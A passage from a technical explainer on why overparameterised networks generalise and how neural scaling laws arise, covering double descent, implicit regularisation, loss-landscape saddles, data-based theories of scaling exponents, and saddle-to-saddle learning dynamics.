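|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 110 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 11 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 1.0 |

The totals leave out the noise in the new labels. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) derives the limits of the two formulas for very large n and p. These limits are p/(n − p) and n/(p − n), which would give 9 and 10 at the two sizes nearest the peak.

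With 90 features, 100 examples barely determine some combinations of the weights, so small amounts of noise produce large errors in them. At 110 features, the model has to match the noise exactly and has little freedom in how to do so, which again takes large weights. A model with 1,000 features can match the same noise by making tiny changes to hundreds of weights, and these changes hardly affect its predictions for new inputs.

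The bias instead rises past 100 features. Below 100 it is zero, because the model contains the true function. Above 100, the examples constrain only 100 of the p directions, so the minimum-norm solution recovers on average a fraction n/p of each true weight. The squared bias is (1 − n/p)², or 0.81 at 1,000 features. The total error at that size is no better than always predicting zero. The error does descend a second time in this example, but the final model has learned almost nothing. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) recommends measuring bias and variance separately, because test error alone doesn't show how each changes.

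### Why the training procedure prefers some solutions

In a linear model, gradient descent starting from zero weights finds the minimum-norm solution. Suppose there is a single training example with features (1, 2) and label 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit it, including (5, 0). But every gradient step adds a multiple of (1, 2), so the weights are always a multiple of (1, 2). They stop at (1, 2), whose squares add up to 5, compared with 25 for (5, 0). Zhang and colleagues give the general argument. Researchers call this implicit regularisation because it comes from the training procedure, not from an added penalty.

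Whether the preference helps depends on the data. Atanasov's group shows how in ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. With unlimited data, a penalty of strength κ multiplies the weight of a feature with variance v by v/(v + κ). This hardly changes the weights of strong features, whose variance is far above κ, and suppresses those of weak ones.

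With limited data, the variances and correlations in the sample differ randomly from the true ones. Atanasov's group finds that these fluctuations have the same effect on the average solution as a stronger penalty, so a regression with penalty λ behaves on average like one with unlimited data and a larger penalty κ. With more features than examples, κ is above zero even if the engineer sets λ to zero. It then takes the value at which

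Σ v/(v + κ) = n

where the sum runs over all the features. Each term is the fraction of one feature's weight that the model learns, and the fractions add up to the number of examples. Physicists use the word renormalisation for this kind of step, in which random fine detail changes the effective value of a parameter.

Suppose the 100 examples have 10 strong features with variance 1, which carry all the signal, and 1,000 weak features with variance 0.01, which carry none. Then κ is 0.1, because 10/1.1 + 10/0.11 = 100. The model learns 91% of each strong weight but would learn only 9% of a weak one. The group's error formula gives 0.01 for the signal and 0.20 for the noise, a total of about 0.21, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. The model therefore predicts well even though it has ten times as many features as examples and fits every noisy label exactly. If the weak features carried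 the signal instead, the error would be about 1.2.

The paper, published in the *Journal of Statistical Mechanics* in 2026, analyzes ridge regression and linear models built on random features. Some of the coverage went too far. In the headline of its article *ChatGPT, Claude und Co*, Spektrum announced that the riddle of language models had been solved, and the article described the model as a small neural network. According to Europa Press, Pehlevan suggested that the same mechanism might explain why neural networks avoid overfitting. Atanasov compared the field to astronomy after Kepler, which had empirical laws but no theory of gravity.

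Many researchers describe the preference for small or smooth solutions as a form of Occam's razor. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this description relies on the authority of the older theorems, which were about the capacity of a whole class of models. Whether an individual function counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it, and they know of no comparable theorem connecting that kind of simplicity to good predictions. The regression example supports their objection, since the same preference for small weights succeeds or fails depending on which features carry the signal.

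Zhang's group had already found that a smaller norm need not mean a better model. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, wavelet preprocessing raised the norm of the minimum-norm solution from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error, from 1.2% to 0.6%. An explanation of why deep networks generalise therefore needs some fact about the data as well as the algorithm. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) judged that no satisfactory explanation existed yet. Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that such a theory is still emerging.

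### Language models mostly read their text once

Classical overfitting is not the main risk for large language models, because developers mostly train them for about one pass over the data. At each step, the model predicts text it has not seen before, and the training program then uses that text to update the weights. The loss on each new batch is therefore a test loss, except on passages that occur more than once in the data, and memorising the quirks of earlier documents does not lower it. Overfitting shows up as a gap between training loss and test loss, and that gap stays small when the model sees the data only once.

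The ratio of parameters to data is also very different. Zhang's CIFAR10 network had 33 parameters for each training image, while Chinchilla had 20 training tokens for each parameter and Llama 3 70B had more than 200. Chinchilla's loss was about 1.94, so it was far from fitting its text perfectly. Limited data still hurts such a model, but in the Chinchilla formula, adding parameters never increases the loss.

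The old argument that huge networks will overfit applies increasingly as training data is repeated. A model can lower its training loss on a repeated passage by memorising it, so that loss no longer measures performance on new text. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that up to about four passes over the same text were almost as good as the same amount of new text, but the benefit of further passes shrank towards nothing.

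Repeating a small part of the data many times can do more damage. Hernandez and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, so that it made up a tenth of the training text. A model with 800 million parameters then did only about as well as one half its size. They suspected that memorising the repeated text had used up much of the network's capacity. In some runs, the test loss also rose partway through training and then fell again, which is double descent in a language model.

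### The argument from bad minima

Huge networks were expected to get stuck during training because the loss, as a function of the weights, is not a single bowl. Gradient descent uses only the local slope, so it can stop wherever the slope is zero. If most of those points are valleys far above the lowest one, training will usually end in a bad valley, and a larger network will have even more of them. The weak premise in this argument is that most points with zero slope are bad valleys.

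A point with zero slope is a minimum only if the loss curves upwards in every direction. If it curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, the point is a saddle, like a mountain pass, and the loss can still decrease. A network with N parameters has N independent directions of curvature. If each were equally likely to curve up or down, regardless of the others, the chance of a minimum would be 1/2^N, which is about one in a thousand for 10 parameters and one in 10³⁰ for 100.

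Real curvatures aren't independent coin tosses, so this calculation is only suggestive. Yann Dauphin and colleagues made a better case in 2014, using a result from statistical physics about random functions of many variables. In such functions, points with zero slope and a high value usually have many downward directions, and nearly all true minima are close to the lowest value. Dauphin's group then searched for points of zero slope in small networks trained on images and found the same pattern, with a larger share of downward directions at points where the loss was higher.

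Saddles can still slow training. The slope around them is tiny, so the loss may stay almost flat for a long time and look as if it had reached a minimum. Dauphin's group thought this was the real difficulty and proposed an algorithm to deal with it. In ordinary training, the random choice of examples for each batch adds noise to the steps, which helps move the weights away from a saddle.

Extra parameters make the problem easier in another way. Let r be the list of errors on n training examples, and let J be the matrix that records how much each prediction changes with each parameter. For squared error and very small steps, the errors change at the rate

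dr/dt = −JJᵀr

JJᵀ is a square matrix with one row for each example. As long as none of its eigenvalues is zero, training can't get stuck, and the errors shrink to zero. The eigenvalues can all be nonzero only if the network has at least as many parameters as there are examples. In 2019, Du et al. and Allen-Zhu et al. proved that in sufficiently wide networks the eigenvalues stay away from zero throughout training, so gradient descent fits the training set.

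These proofs require networks far wider than any used in practice, and the weights barely move from their starting values. Zhao notes that a theorem about this lazy regime may explain convergence without explaining how networks learn features. For deep learning more generally, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, in *Deep learning*, only conjecture that overparameterisation lets gradient methods find solutions that fit the data exactly.

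The proofs don't apply to transformers trained on large collections of text. Chinchilla was trained on far more tokens than it has parameters, so some eigenvalues of its JJᵀ must be zero. The result from physics is about random functions, and nobody has shown that a transformer's loss behaves like one. Engineers also usually train transformers with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam adjusts the step size separately for each parameter.

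The evidence that transformers don't get badly stuck is therefore practical and indirect. As mentioned earlier, changing the random starting weights can move the final loss by up to 4%. If runs often ended in minima with very different losses, the spread should be much wider. But all the runs could still be stopping a similar amount above the best possible loss, which nobody knows for a transformer of a given size. Large runs do sometimes fail, for instance when the loss suddenly shoots up, but this is due to instability rather than bad minima.

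For image networks, Zhang's experiment is stronger evidence, since gradient descent drove the training error to zero even when the labels had no pattern. Zhang and colleagues also concluded that the reasons training is easy must be different from the reasons networks generalise, because training was easy whether or not the resulting model generalised.

### Why neither reply gives a power law

An error curve that never rises can still have many shapes. In the regression example with equally strong features, the error is close to p/n once there are many more examples than features, so doubling the data halves it. In the two Chinchilla fits, doubling the data lowers the data term by only 18% or 23%. Atanasov and colleagues derive slow power laws like these by assuming that the feature variances and signal strength both fall off as powers. If the features instead come in a few groups with widely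 separated variances, the same equations can produce an error curve with several peaks, even without label noise.

The results on optimisation also do not explain the shape of the curve. Even a proof that training always finds the best weights for a transformer would not establish how low the loss is at those weights, so it would not explain why doubling the number of parameters removes about a fifth of the size term both at 70 million parameters and at 10 billion.

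## Power laws inherited from the data

One family of theories traces the power law in the loss to the data. A few patterns in text matter constantly, such as the space after a full stop, while a very long list of others matter more and more rarely. If the importance of patterns falls as a power law along the list, the reducible loss also follows a power law as a model learns patterns further down it. The theories disagree about what the patterns are and what a model needs to learn more of them. The review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) counts at least three distinct explanations and describes the causes as poorly understood.

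A scaling exponent of 1 does not require special data. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri et al., 2021) shows that when a network of fixed size is trained on a growing number of examples, D, the gap between its loss and the final value shrinks as 1/D, because random sampling errors average out at that rate. Measured exponents were close to 1 in this situation for several kinds of network and dataset. Language models have much smaller exponents. In the paper's framework, small exponents arise when either data or parameters are effectively unlimited and the other still limits how much detail the network can capture, and their size depends on the data.

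### Covering a surface

Suppose a model has to learn a smooth function of d numbers, each between 0 and 1. It could cut this d-dimensional space into small cubes with sides of length s and store one value for each, which takes N = s^−d values. The function changes by an amount proportional to s within a cube, so the squared error is proportional to s². If the model instead fits a sloping plane in each cube, it misses only the curvature. The error is then proportional to s² and the squared error to s⁴:

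L ∝ s⁴ = N^(−4/d)

This applies to networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged, because these networks compute functions made of linear pieces. The cross-entropy loss has the same exponent because, for small errors, its excess over the minimum is proportional to the squared error.

Halving the cubes' side length s divides the loss by 16 but multiplies the number of cubes by 2^d in d dimensions. That reduction in loss takes four times as many parameters in two dimensions and about a million times as many in 20.

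By this argument, learning from photographs should be hopelessly slow, because each photograph contains thousands of numbers. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed that a trained network maps its inputs to a surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold, and that d is the dimension of this surface. For a language model, the surface would include only the properties of the preceding text that help predict the next token. Bahri and colleagues extended the argument to training data. On a d-dimensional surface, D random points lie about D^(−1/d) apart. A smooth network that is correct at those points makes errors only between them, and the same reasoning again gives an exponent of 4/d.

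Sharma and Kaplan predicted an exponent of at least 4/d. It equals 4/d for functions with no special structure and can be larger for functions with a simple structure, which are easier to learn. Their theory explains why power laws extend so far, because even a modest gain in resolution takes a huge increase in model size when d is large. If transformers and LSTMs, an older type of language model, both find a surface of the same dimension, the theory would also explain why their exponents are similar.

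Testing the theory requires measuring d separately. Sharma and Kaplan took the activations in a network's last hidden layer for thousands of inputs, and divided each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. In d dimensions, this ratio is below μ for a fraction 1 − μ^−d of the points. The median ratio is about 1.41 in two dimensions but only 1.04 in 20, where a point's closest neighbours are nearly all equally far away.

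They first tested small "student" networks that learned to imitate a random "teacher" network with 2 to 19 inputs. The measured dimension was close to 4/α throughout. They then summed the outputs of separate teachers, each with its own inputs. The measured dimension was roughly the sum of the teachers' dimensions, but the exponent α depended only on the largest of them, as the theory predicts for a network that can learn each teacher independently. When they replaced the squared error with other powers of the error, the exponent changed by the predicted amount.

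Results for real images were mixed. Sharma and Kaplan found good agreement on CIFAR10 but less clear power laws on three other image datasets, and Bahri's group described the relationship on standard datasets as "less clear". Bahri's group also found that the exponent stayed the same when they merged the 100 classes of a dataset related to CIFAR10 into fewer, broader ones, but changed considerably when they added noise to CIFAR10 images. This suggests that the exponent depends more on the inputs than on the task.

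The theory fits language worst. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in the smallest GPT-2. These results are still consistent with an exponent of at least 4/d, since 4/90 is only 0.044, but such a loose bound is a weak test. Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34, which allows for the floor, would imply about 12 dimensions and make the gap much wider. The measurement is also unreliable above about 20 dimensions, where it usually underestimates the dimension. For tokens from a single passage of text, it gave about 7, so a single number may not describe the surface.

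### The tail of a spectrum

A dataset varies more in some directions than in others. Its spectrum is the list of variances along a set of uncorrelated directions, from largest to smallest. These are the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix. Suppose they fall as a power law:

λᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α)

Consider a linear model whose target depends equally strongly on every direction. If it has learned the first n directions perfectly and nothing about the others, the error that remains is the sum of the other variances:

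Σ λᵢ over i > n ∝ n^−α

A model with N parameters can represent about N directions, and D examples determine about D of them. The loss therefore falls as N^−α when model size is the limit and as D^−α when the amount of data is. The sum is exact only if the model learns the directions strictly in order, but Bahri and colleagues derived the same exponents without assuming this.

The scaling law depends on the power law in the spectrum. If every direction had the same variance, the error would fall linearly with the number of directions learned, reaching zero when all were learned. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) confirms that linear regression on such data has no scaling law.

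A small colour image with 3,072 numbers varies in at most 3,072 directions, so a linear model can't make use of more parameters than that. The nonlinear function in a network layer creates new directions. Maloney and colleagues found that even when the layer's weights are random, the variances of the new directions continue the power law of the original data. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (Paquette, Xiao and Zhu, 2026) proves a related result: for normally distributed inputs, a random layer with a polynomial activation keeps the exponent of the input spectrum, apart from a logarithmic correction.

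In Maloney's model, the data come from a hidden space with a finite number of dimensions, and the power law in the spectrum ends at that number. Once the number of features in the network or examples in the training set exceeds it, the loss stops following the usual scaling law and can plateau. Experiments on language models had shown no sign of this, but nobody knows how many dimensions the hidden space would have for text. In the model, it is also best to increase parameters and data in equal proportion, as Hoffmann's group recommended for Chinchilla.

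The spectral theory includes the manifold theory as a special case. Any function on a surface can be built from waves, and on a d-dimensional surface the number of waves with frequency up to f grows as f^d. If a function is smooth, its high-frequency waves must be weak. Bahri and colleagues show that this limits the nth variance to about n^−(1+t/d), where t measures the smoothness. If the variances fall as slowly as this limit allows, the exponent is t/d, which is again inversely proportional to the dimension.

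The evidence comes mainly from linear models. Bahri's group passed images of handwritten digits through random networks and trained a linear model on the outputs. The spectra were close to power laws, and their exponents matched those of the loss as a function of both parameters and data.

However, the spectrum in these models is fixed before training starts, while a language model changes its features as it learns. The group found that trained features scaled noticeably better than random ones. Maloney and colleagues also warn that their results may not carry over to networks that learn their representations. If training changes the spectrum, measuring it in the raw data is not enough to predict the exponent. Researchers could measure it in the trained network instead, but they would still have to explain how training shaped it.

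### Learning the commonest skills first

In long texts, the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common one, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often. This pattern is called Zipf's law, after the linguist George Zipf. In 2021 Marcus Hutter studied a simple learner that learns a feature the first time that feature appears in the training data, and found that when feature frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, the learner's error follows a power law.

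Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, applied the idea to everything a language model learns. They assumed that this consists of separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they called quanta, and that a model either has a given quantum or lacks it. A quantum could be a fact, a rule of grammar or the ability to continue a numbered list. They also assumed that models learn the most useful quanta first, and that the kth quantum is needed for a fraction of predictions

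p_k ∝ k^−(1+α)

If each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it is needed, a model with the first n quanta has a reducible loss proportional to the total frequency of the rest, which scales as n^−α. This is the same sum as for spectra, with skills in place of directions. The frequencies must fall slightly faster than the 1/k of Zipf's law, because with exactly 1/k, α would be zero and the loss would not follow a power law.

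If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the size exponent is α. Data works differently, because rare quanta take more text to learn. Suppose a model needs τ examples of a quantum. In D examples, the kth quantum occurs about Dp_k times, so the last one the model can learn satisfies

D p_n = τ, which gives n ∝ D^(1/(1+α)) and L − E ∝ D^(−α/(1+α))

With α = 0.3, the data exponent is 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23. Ten times as many parameters would then allow ten times as many quanta and halve the reducible loss, while ten times as much data would allow only about six times as many quanta and reduce that loss by 41%.

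Michaud and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies they set to follow a power law with α = 0.4. Each input had 500 bits that indicated the subtask, followed by 100 random bits. In each subtask, the network had to work out whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. Networks with a single hidden layer learned each subtask abruptly, usually the common ones first. The average loss over all subtasks still fell as a smooth power law in parameters, data and training steps.

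The exponents did not match the theory exactly. The predicted exponent for training steps was 0.29, but the measured value was about 0.45, because rare subtasks took less extra time than expected. The data exponent was also higher than predicted when α was small, which the group attributed to stopping training early to avoid overfitting. The experiment shows that many sudden improvements can add up to a power law, but it can't show that language is made of such subtasks.

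For language, the group used the Pythia models, which are transformers of different sizes trained on the same text. Across the first six models, loss fell as a power law in model size with an exponent of 0.083, but the seventh broke the trend. For some tokens the loss dropped sharply at a certain model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. The theory can explain this if most tokens depend on several quanta, but that makes it harder to refute, since a continuous process would also produce gradual improvement. Because there was only one training run for each size, some of the sharp drops may have been noise.

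They then tried to find individual quanta. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and for each one calculated the gradient, the direction in which training would change the weights. If two predictions use the same part of the network, their gradients should point in similar directions. A clustering program grouped the tokens by the similarity of their gradients, and many of the groups made sense, such as one containing numbers that continued a sequence.

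If the groups were quanta, their sizes should fall with a slope of −1.08, since the measured exponent α was 0.083. The measured slope was about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, and the researchers described this as within the margin of error. However, α is only the part of the slope beyond 1, so the result is compatible with any α from about 0.04 to 0.44. The 0.083 also seems to come from a fit without a floor on the loss. Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34 would predict a slope of −1.34, slightly closer to the measurement. When the researchers applied the method to the artificial subtasks, whose true slope was −1.4, it gave about −1.1. The groups therefore barely test the theory, though they are interesting as a catalogue of what a small model can do.

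The theory also predicts how the two exponents in a scaling law are related, and this prediction is easier to check. The last column gives the data exponent that the theory implies for each measured size exponent.

| Fit | Size exponent | Data exponent | Data exponent implied by quanta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.071 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
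| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.26 |

The published Chinchilla exponents are fairly close to the quanta theory's prediction, as Michaud and colleagues noted, though they considered the available measurements too messy to settle the matter. The later refit is closer to the equal exponents of the manifold and spectral theories. In Kaplan's results, the data exponent is larger than the size exponent, which contradicts the quanta theory.

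Michaud's group thought the theory's riskiest assumption was that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces. The theory also treats parameters and data as separate limits, although larger networks need fewer examples to reach a given loss. And it doesn't account for the possibility that some skills depend on others, which would change the order in which a model learns them.

In 2024 Jinyeop Song and colleagues proposed a variant called the resource model, in which subtasks share a network's neurons. The loss on each subtask is inversely proportional to the number of neurons it has, so a larger network improves on all of them at once. If developers increase depth in step with width, the parameter count grows as the cube of the width, which gives an exponent of one third. That is close to Chinchilla's 0.34, but in this model it comes from the network's shape and doesn't require a power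 law in the data.

### Predicting the exponent from text

None of these theories had predicted a language model's exponent from measurements of its training text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) attempted this in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They proposed that more training text improves a model mainly by letting it use words further back. Their derivation needs two measurements of the text.

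The first is how much a longer context helps. Let Hₙ be the conditional entropy of the next token given the n tokens before it, meaning the lowest average loss that any model could reach with that context. It falls as n grows, and the group assumed that it approaches its limit H∞ as a power law:

Hₙ − H∞ ∝ n^−γ

The other measurement is how strongly tokens n places apart are related. For every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, the group calculated how much more or less often they occur n places apart than they would by chance. These numbers form a matrix C(n), and its largest singular value measures the strongest relationship at that distance. The group found that this also falls roughly as a power law:

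‖C(n)‖ ∝ n^−β

A model can only use a relationship that stands out from chance in its training text. In a sample of D tokens, random fluctuations in these frequencies have a size of about 1/√D. The strongest relationship at distance n is therefore detectable only if n^−β is larger than a constant times 1/√D. The greatest usable distance, n*, is the one at which they are equal:

n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

Now suppose the model makes nearly the best possible use of the last n* tokens and no use of anything earlier. Its loss is then about H at n*, and substituting n* into the formula for entropy gives

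L − H∞ ∝ (n*)^−γ ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

The data exponent is therefore γ/(2β), a property of the text alone, provided the model quickly learns to use the context within its reach. If errors within that range shrink more slowly, with an exponent δ below γ/(2β), the loss also falls with exponent δ. The group expects this to happen in shallow networks and in models that only count word sequences.

They tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each dataset they trained transformers on samples of different sizes and checked that a larger network would not have done better.

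| Dataset | Entropy exponent γ | Correlation exponent β | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

Using the TinyStories figures, ten times as much text makes the usable context 3.7 times as long and lowers the reducible loss by about 35%. The measured exponents were close to the predictions. For WikiText, a fit to all eight dataset sizes gave a 95% interval of 0.147 to 0.161. For TinyStories, a fit to the five smallest samples gave 0.177 to 0.195, but a fit to all twelve gave 0.149 to 0.175, mostly below the predicted range. The group expects the formula to fail once the usable context approaches the maximum length a model can read.

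A more demanding test is to examine the loss for each context length separately. According to the theory, a model starts to benefit from the nth token back once D reaches a threshold proportional to n^(2β), so on TinyStories, doubling the distance should take about 3.4 times as much text. Dividing D by n^(2β) and multiplying the loss by n^γ should then make the curves for all context lengths coincide. The rescaled curves matched closely on both datasets, with no further adjustment. This is better evidence for the proposed mechanism than the exponents are, because a theory could easily get one slope right by accident. The group also found that the errors for contexts of up to 12 tokens shrank faster than the overall loss, as the derivation requires.

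The measurements are less independent of neural networks than the formula suggests. Nearly every long sequence of words occurs only once, so nobody can calculate Hₙ for long contexts by counting. The group instead estimated γ from the losses of its best-trained models. Several transformer designs gave consistent values, and so did two models that aren't transformers, Mamba and one based on counting sequences. Estimating γ for a new collection of text would still require training a good model on it.

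The fits also appear to leave out the floor, which would make both γ and the measured data exponent too small. The two could still agree, because they would shrink together, but neither would be comparable with Chinchilla's exponents.

Some of the measurements are also fragile. The estimate of γ for WikiText rests on only three context lengths. The correlations in WikiText follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and a different one beyond that, and the group used only the first. For a Llama-style model trained on TinyStories, the curves coincided best with β at about 0.65. That value would predict an exponent of 0.25, but the model's loss followed the originally predicted exponent of 0.185.

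The usable context in these experiments was never more than a few tens of tokens. By the WikiText figures, training on ten thousand times as much text would extend it about 130-fold, to thousands of tokens. But this assumes that correlations keep falling at the same rate, and that rate already changes at 32 tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether their account holds for models that train on trillions of tokens and read 100,000 or more at a time. Their account also doesn't cover the size exponent.

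### Why data might follow power laws

These theories explain one power law by assuming another. It is natural to ask why text should have this structure in the first place.

The usual explanation for the power law in correlations is that language is hierarchical, with words forming phrases, phrases forming sentences and sentences forming longer passages. A simple model treats a text as a tree in which every branch splits in two. Neighbouring words are often joined one level up, while words n places apart are typically joined about log₂ n levels up. If each level halves the correlation, the correlation falls as 1/n, which is a power law with β = 1. If each word instead depended only on the one before, correlations would pass along the text one word at a time and fall exponentially. Real sentences are less regular than this tree, but the values of 0.88 and 0.94 are close to the model's β of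 1.

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) offers a more general answer based on percolation theory, the study of how random connections form clusters. Brill treats a model's possible inputs as points on a high-dimensional grid. Two neighbouring points are connected if the same rule gives the right answer for both, so a cluster of connected points is a task that a model can learn as a unit. Brill treats the connections as random because a general-purpose learner knows nothing about the task in advance.

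With few connections between points, all the clusters are small. Beyond a critical density, one giant cluster contains most of the connected points. At the critical density there are clusters of every size, and in six or more dimensions the number of clusters with s points is proportional to s^(−5/2). This power law requires no assumption about language. Brill identifies the clusters with quanta and the giant cluster with the data manifold. The quanta and manifold theories would then describe the same kind of data at different densities of connections.

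Brill calculates that α is 1 at the critical density, so the loss should fall with an exponent of about 1 for model size and 0.5 for data. Brill measures model size in effective degrees of freedom and leaves open how these relate to parameters, so only the data exponent can be compared directly with the Chinchilla fits. The predicted 0.5 is well above their 0.28 or 0.37. Brill tested the theory only on simulated clusters, not on text.

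One step in the calculation is also doubtful. Brill treats a cluster's rank k as proportional to the share of points in clusters at least as large, which makes cluster sizes fall as k^−2. Ranking each cluster by the number of larger clusters instead gives k^(−2/3). This decline is too slow for the quanta formula, because most points would belong to small clusters far down the ranking.

The clearest power law also appears only at the critical density, and Brill gives no reason why real data should be near it. Well below that density, large clusters become exponentially rare. Above it, the exponent depends on the dimension of the giant cluster, which would be another quantity to measure. Scaling laws may not require power laws in the data, since Barkeshli's group found scaling laws in models trained on random walks whose statistics contained no built-in power law.

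## How networks learn in stages, and how the stages add up to a smooth curve

Most theories that trace scaling laws to the data assume that a network learns the most important patterns first. Whether it does, and how long each pattern takes to learn, depends on the training dynamics, meaning how the weights change during gradient descent. For some simple networks, researchers have solved the equations for this process exactly. In the solutions, the loss stays almost flat for long periods and drops quickly each time the network learns something new. If there are many drops, spread widely enough over time, they add up to a smooth power law.

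### A linear network with nonlinear dynamics

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) studies networks with no nonlinear function between their layers. With two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂, the output for an input x is W₂W₁x. A single layer could compute the same thing, since the product of two matrices is a matrix. But gradient descent changes the two layers separately, and the change in each depends on the other's current weights.

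The smallest example has one input x, one hidden unit and one output. The weights are a and b, the network's output is abx, and the right answer is sx. If the average of x² is 1, the squared error is proportional to (s − ab)², and gradient descent with very small steps gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where τ sets the unit of time and is inversely proportional to the learning rate. The right-hand sides contain the terms ab² and a²b, so the equations for the weights are nonlinear even though the output is proportional to the input.

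If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, and their product u = ab follows

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Biologists use the same equation for a population growing in a limited space. While u is small, it grows exponentially at a rate of 2s/τ, and it levels off as it approaches s. The curve is S-shaped, and the time it takes to get from a starting value u₀ to a later value u is

t = (τ/2s) ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))]

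The halfway point, u = s/2, comes at about (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀). A network with a single weight w instead follows τ dw/dt = s − w, so its error shrinks exponentially from the start, at a rate that doesn't depend on s. The table compares the two networks for a starting value of 0.001.

| Network | Strength s | Reaches 10% of s | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 1 | 2.4τ | 3.5τ | 4.6τ |
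| Two layers | 0.1 | 12τ | 23τ | 34τ |
| One layer | 1 or 0.1 | 0.1τ | 0.7τ | 2.3τ |

With two layers, a relationship one-tenth as strong takes almost seven times as long to reach its halfway point. The starting value matters much less. Reducing it from 0.001 to one millionth only moves the halfway point of the strong relationship from 3.5τ to 6.9τ. The rise from 10% to 90% still takes 2.2τ, so smaller starting weights make the rise look more sudden compared with the wait before it.

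A network with many inputs and outputs has many such relationships. Singular value decomposition splits the correlations between inputs and outputs into modes, each of which links one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs with a strength s. Saxe's group showed that each mode independently follows the equation for u if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the starting weights line up with the modes. Training doesn't normally start from aligned weights, but simulations that started from small random weights followed the formula closely. A network with a nonlinear activation behaved similarly on one task, though the group thought this similarity was likely to depend on the problem.

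In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), the same three researchers trained linear networks to predict the properties of living things. One small dataset contained a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The distinction between animals and plants explains more of the data than the one between birds and fish, so it has a larger s and a two-layer network learns it sooner. Before the network learns the second distinction, its estimate that a salmon can fly rises, even though the salmon in the data can't fly. It has learned that animals are more likely to fly than plants, but not yet that the bird and the fish differ. The estimate falls once it learns the weaker mode. A single-layer network trained on the same data never makes this mistake.

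A single layer learns all directions at the same speed only if all inputs have the same variance. Otherwise, it learns some directions sooner than others, because the error along each direction shrinks at a rate proportional to the input variance along that direction. Both depth and unequal variances in the data can therefore spread out learning times.

### Plateaus and saddles

If a and b are both exactly zero, neither changes, because each is multiplied by the other. Making both slightly positive lowers the loss, while giving them opposite signs raises it, so this point is a saddle. Small random weights start near it, which causes the first plateau. In a network learning two modes with strengths of 1 and 0.1, the loss then drops until about 5τ and stays nearly flat until about 12τ. During this second plateau, the weights are near another saddle, where the network has learned the strong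 mode but not the weak one. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle learning.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extended the account to ReLU networks, convolutional networks and a form of attention without the softmax. Their argument starts with the best solution for a network with a single hidden unit. Adding a second unit with all-zero weights leaves the output unchanged and the gradient at zero. This point is usually a saddle of the wider network, because using the second unit would lower the loss. Solutions of a narrow network therefore usually reappear as saddles in wider ones.

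Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. A wide network can therefore behave like a much narrower one for a long time. When it leaves a saddle, it can start to use one additional effective unit and then approach the next saddle. The type of unit depends on the architecture. Linear networks add modes, ReLU networks add kinks to the function they compute, convolutional networks add filters, and attention layers add heads.

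Zhang and colleagues found that one part of a network can grow ahead of the rest for different reasons. In linear networks, stronger modes in the data grow faster, whereas in the attention layers they studied, the random starting weights determine which part grows first. The simplified equation du/dt = u² shows why starting weights matter. A unit that starts at 0.02 takes off at time 50, when a unit that started at 0.01 has only reached 0.02. The second unit takes off at time 100. A long plateau in a network with these attention layers therefore need not mean that the next thing to learn is weak or rare in the data.

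Most of the mathematics covers shallow or linear networks. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) describes the path to the second saddle and conjectures the rest of the sequence. For deep ReLU networks, experiments have shown several plateaus, but the theory in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) covers only the escape from the first saddle. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), establishing the pattern over all of training remains an open problem, especially in deeper networks.

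### How sudden steps make a smooth curve

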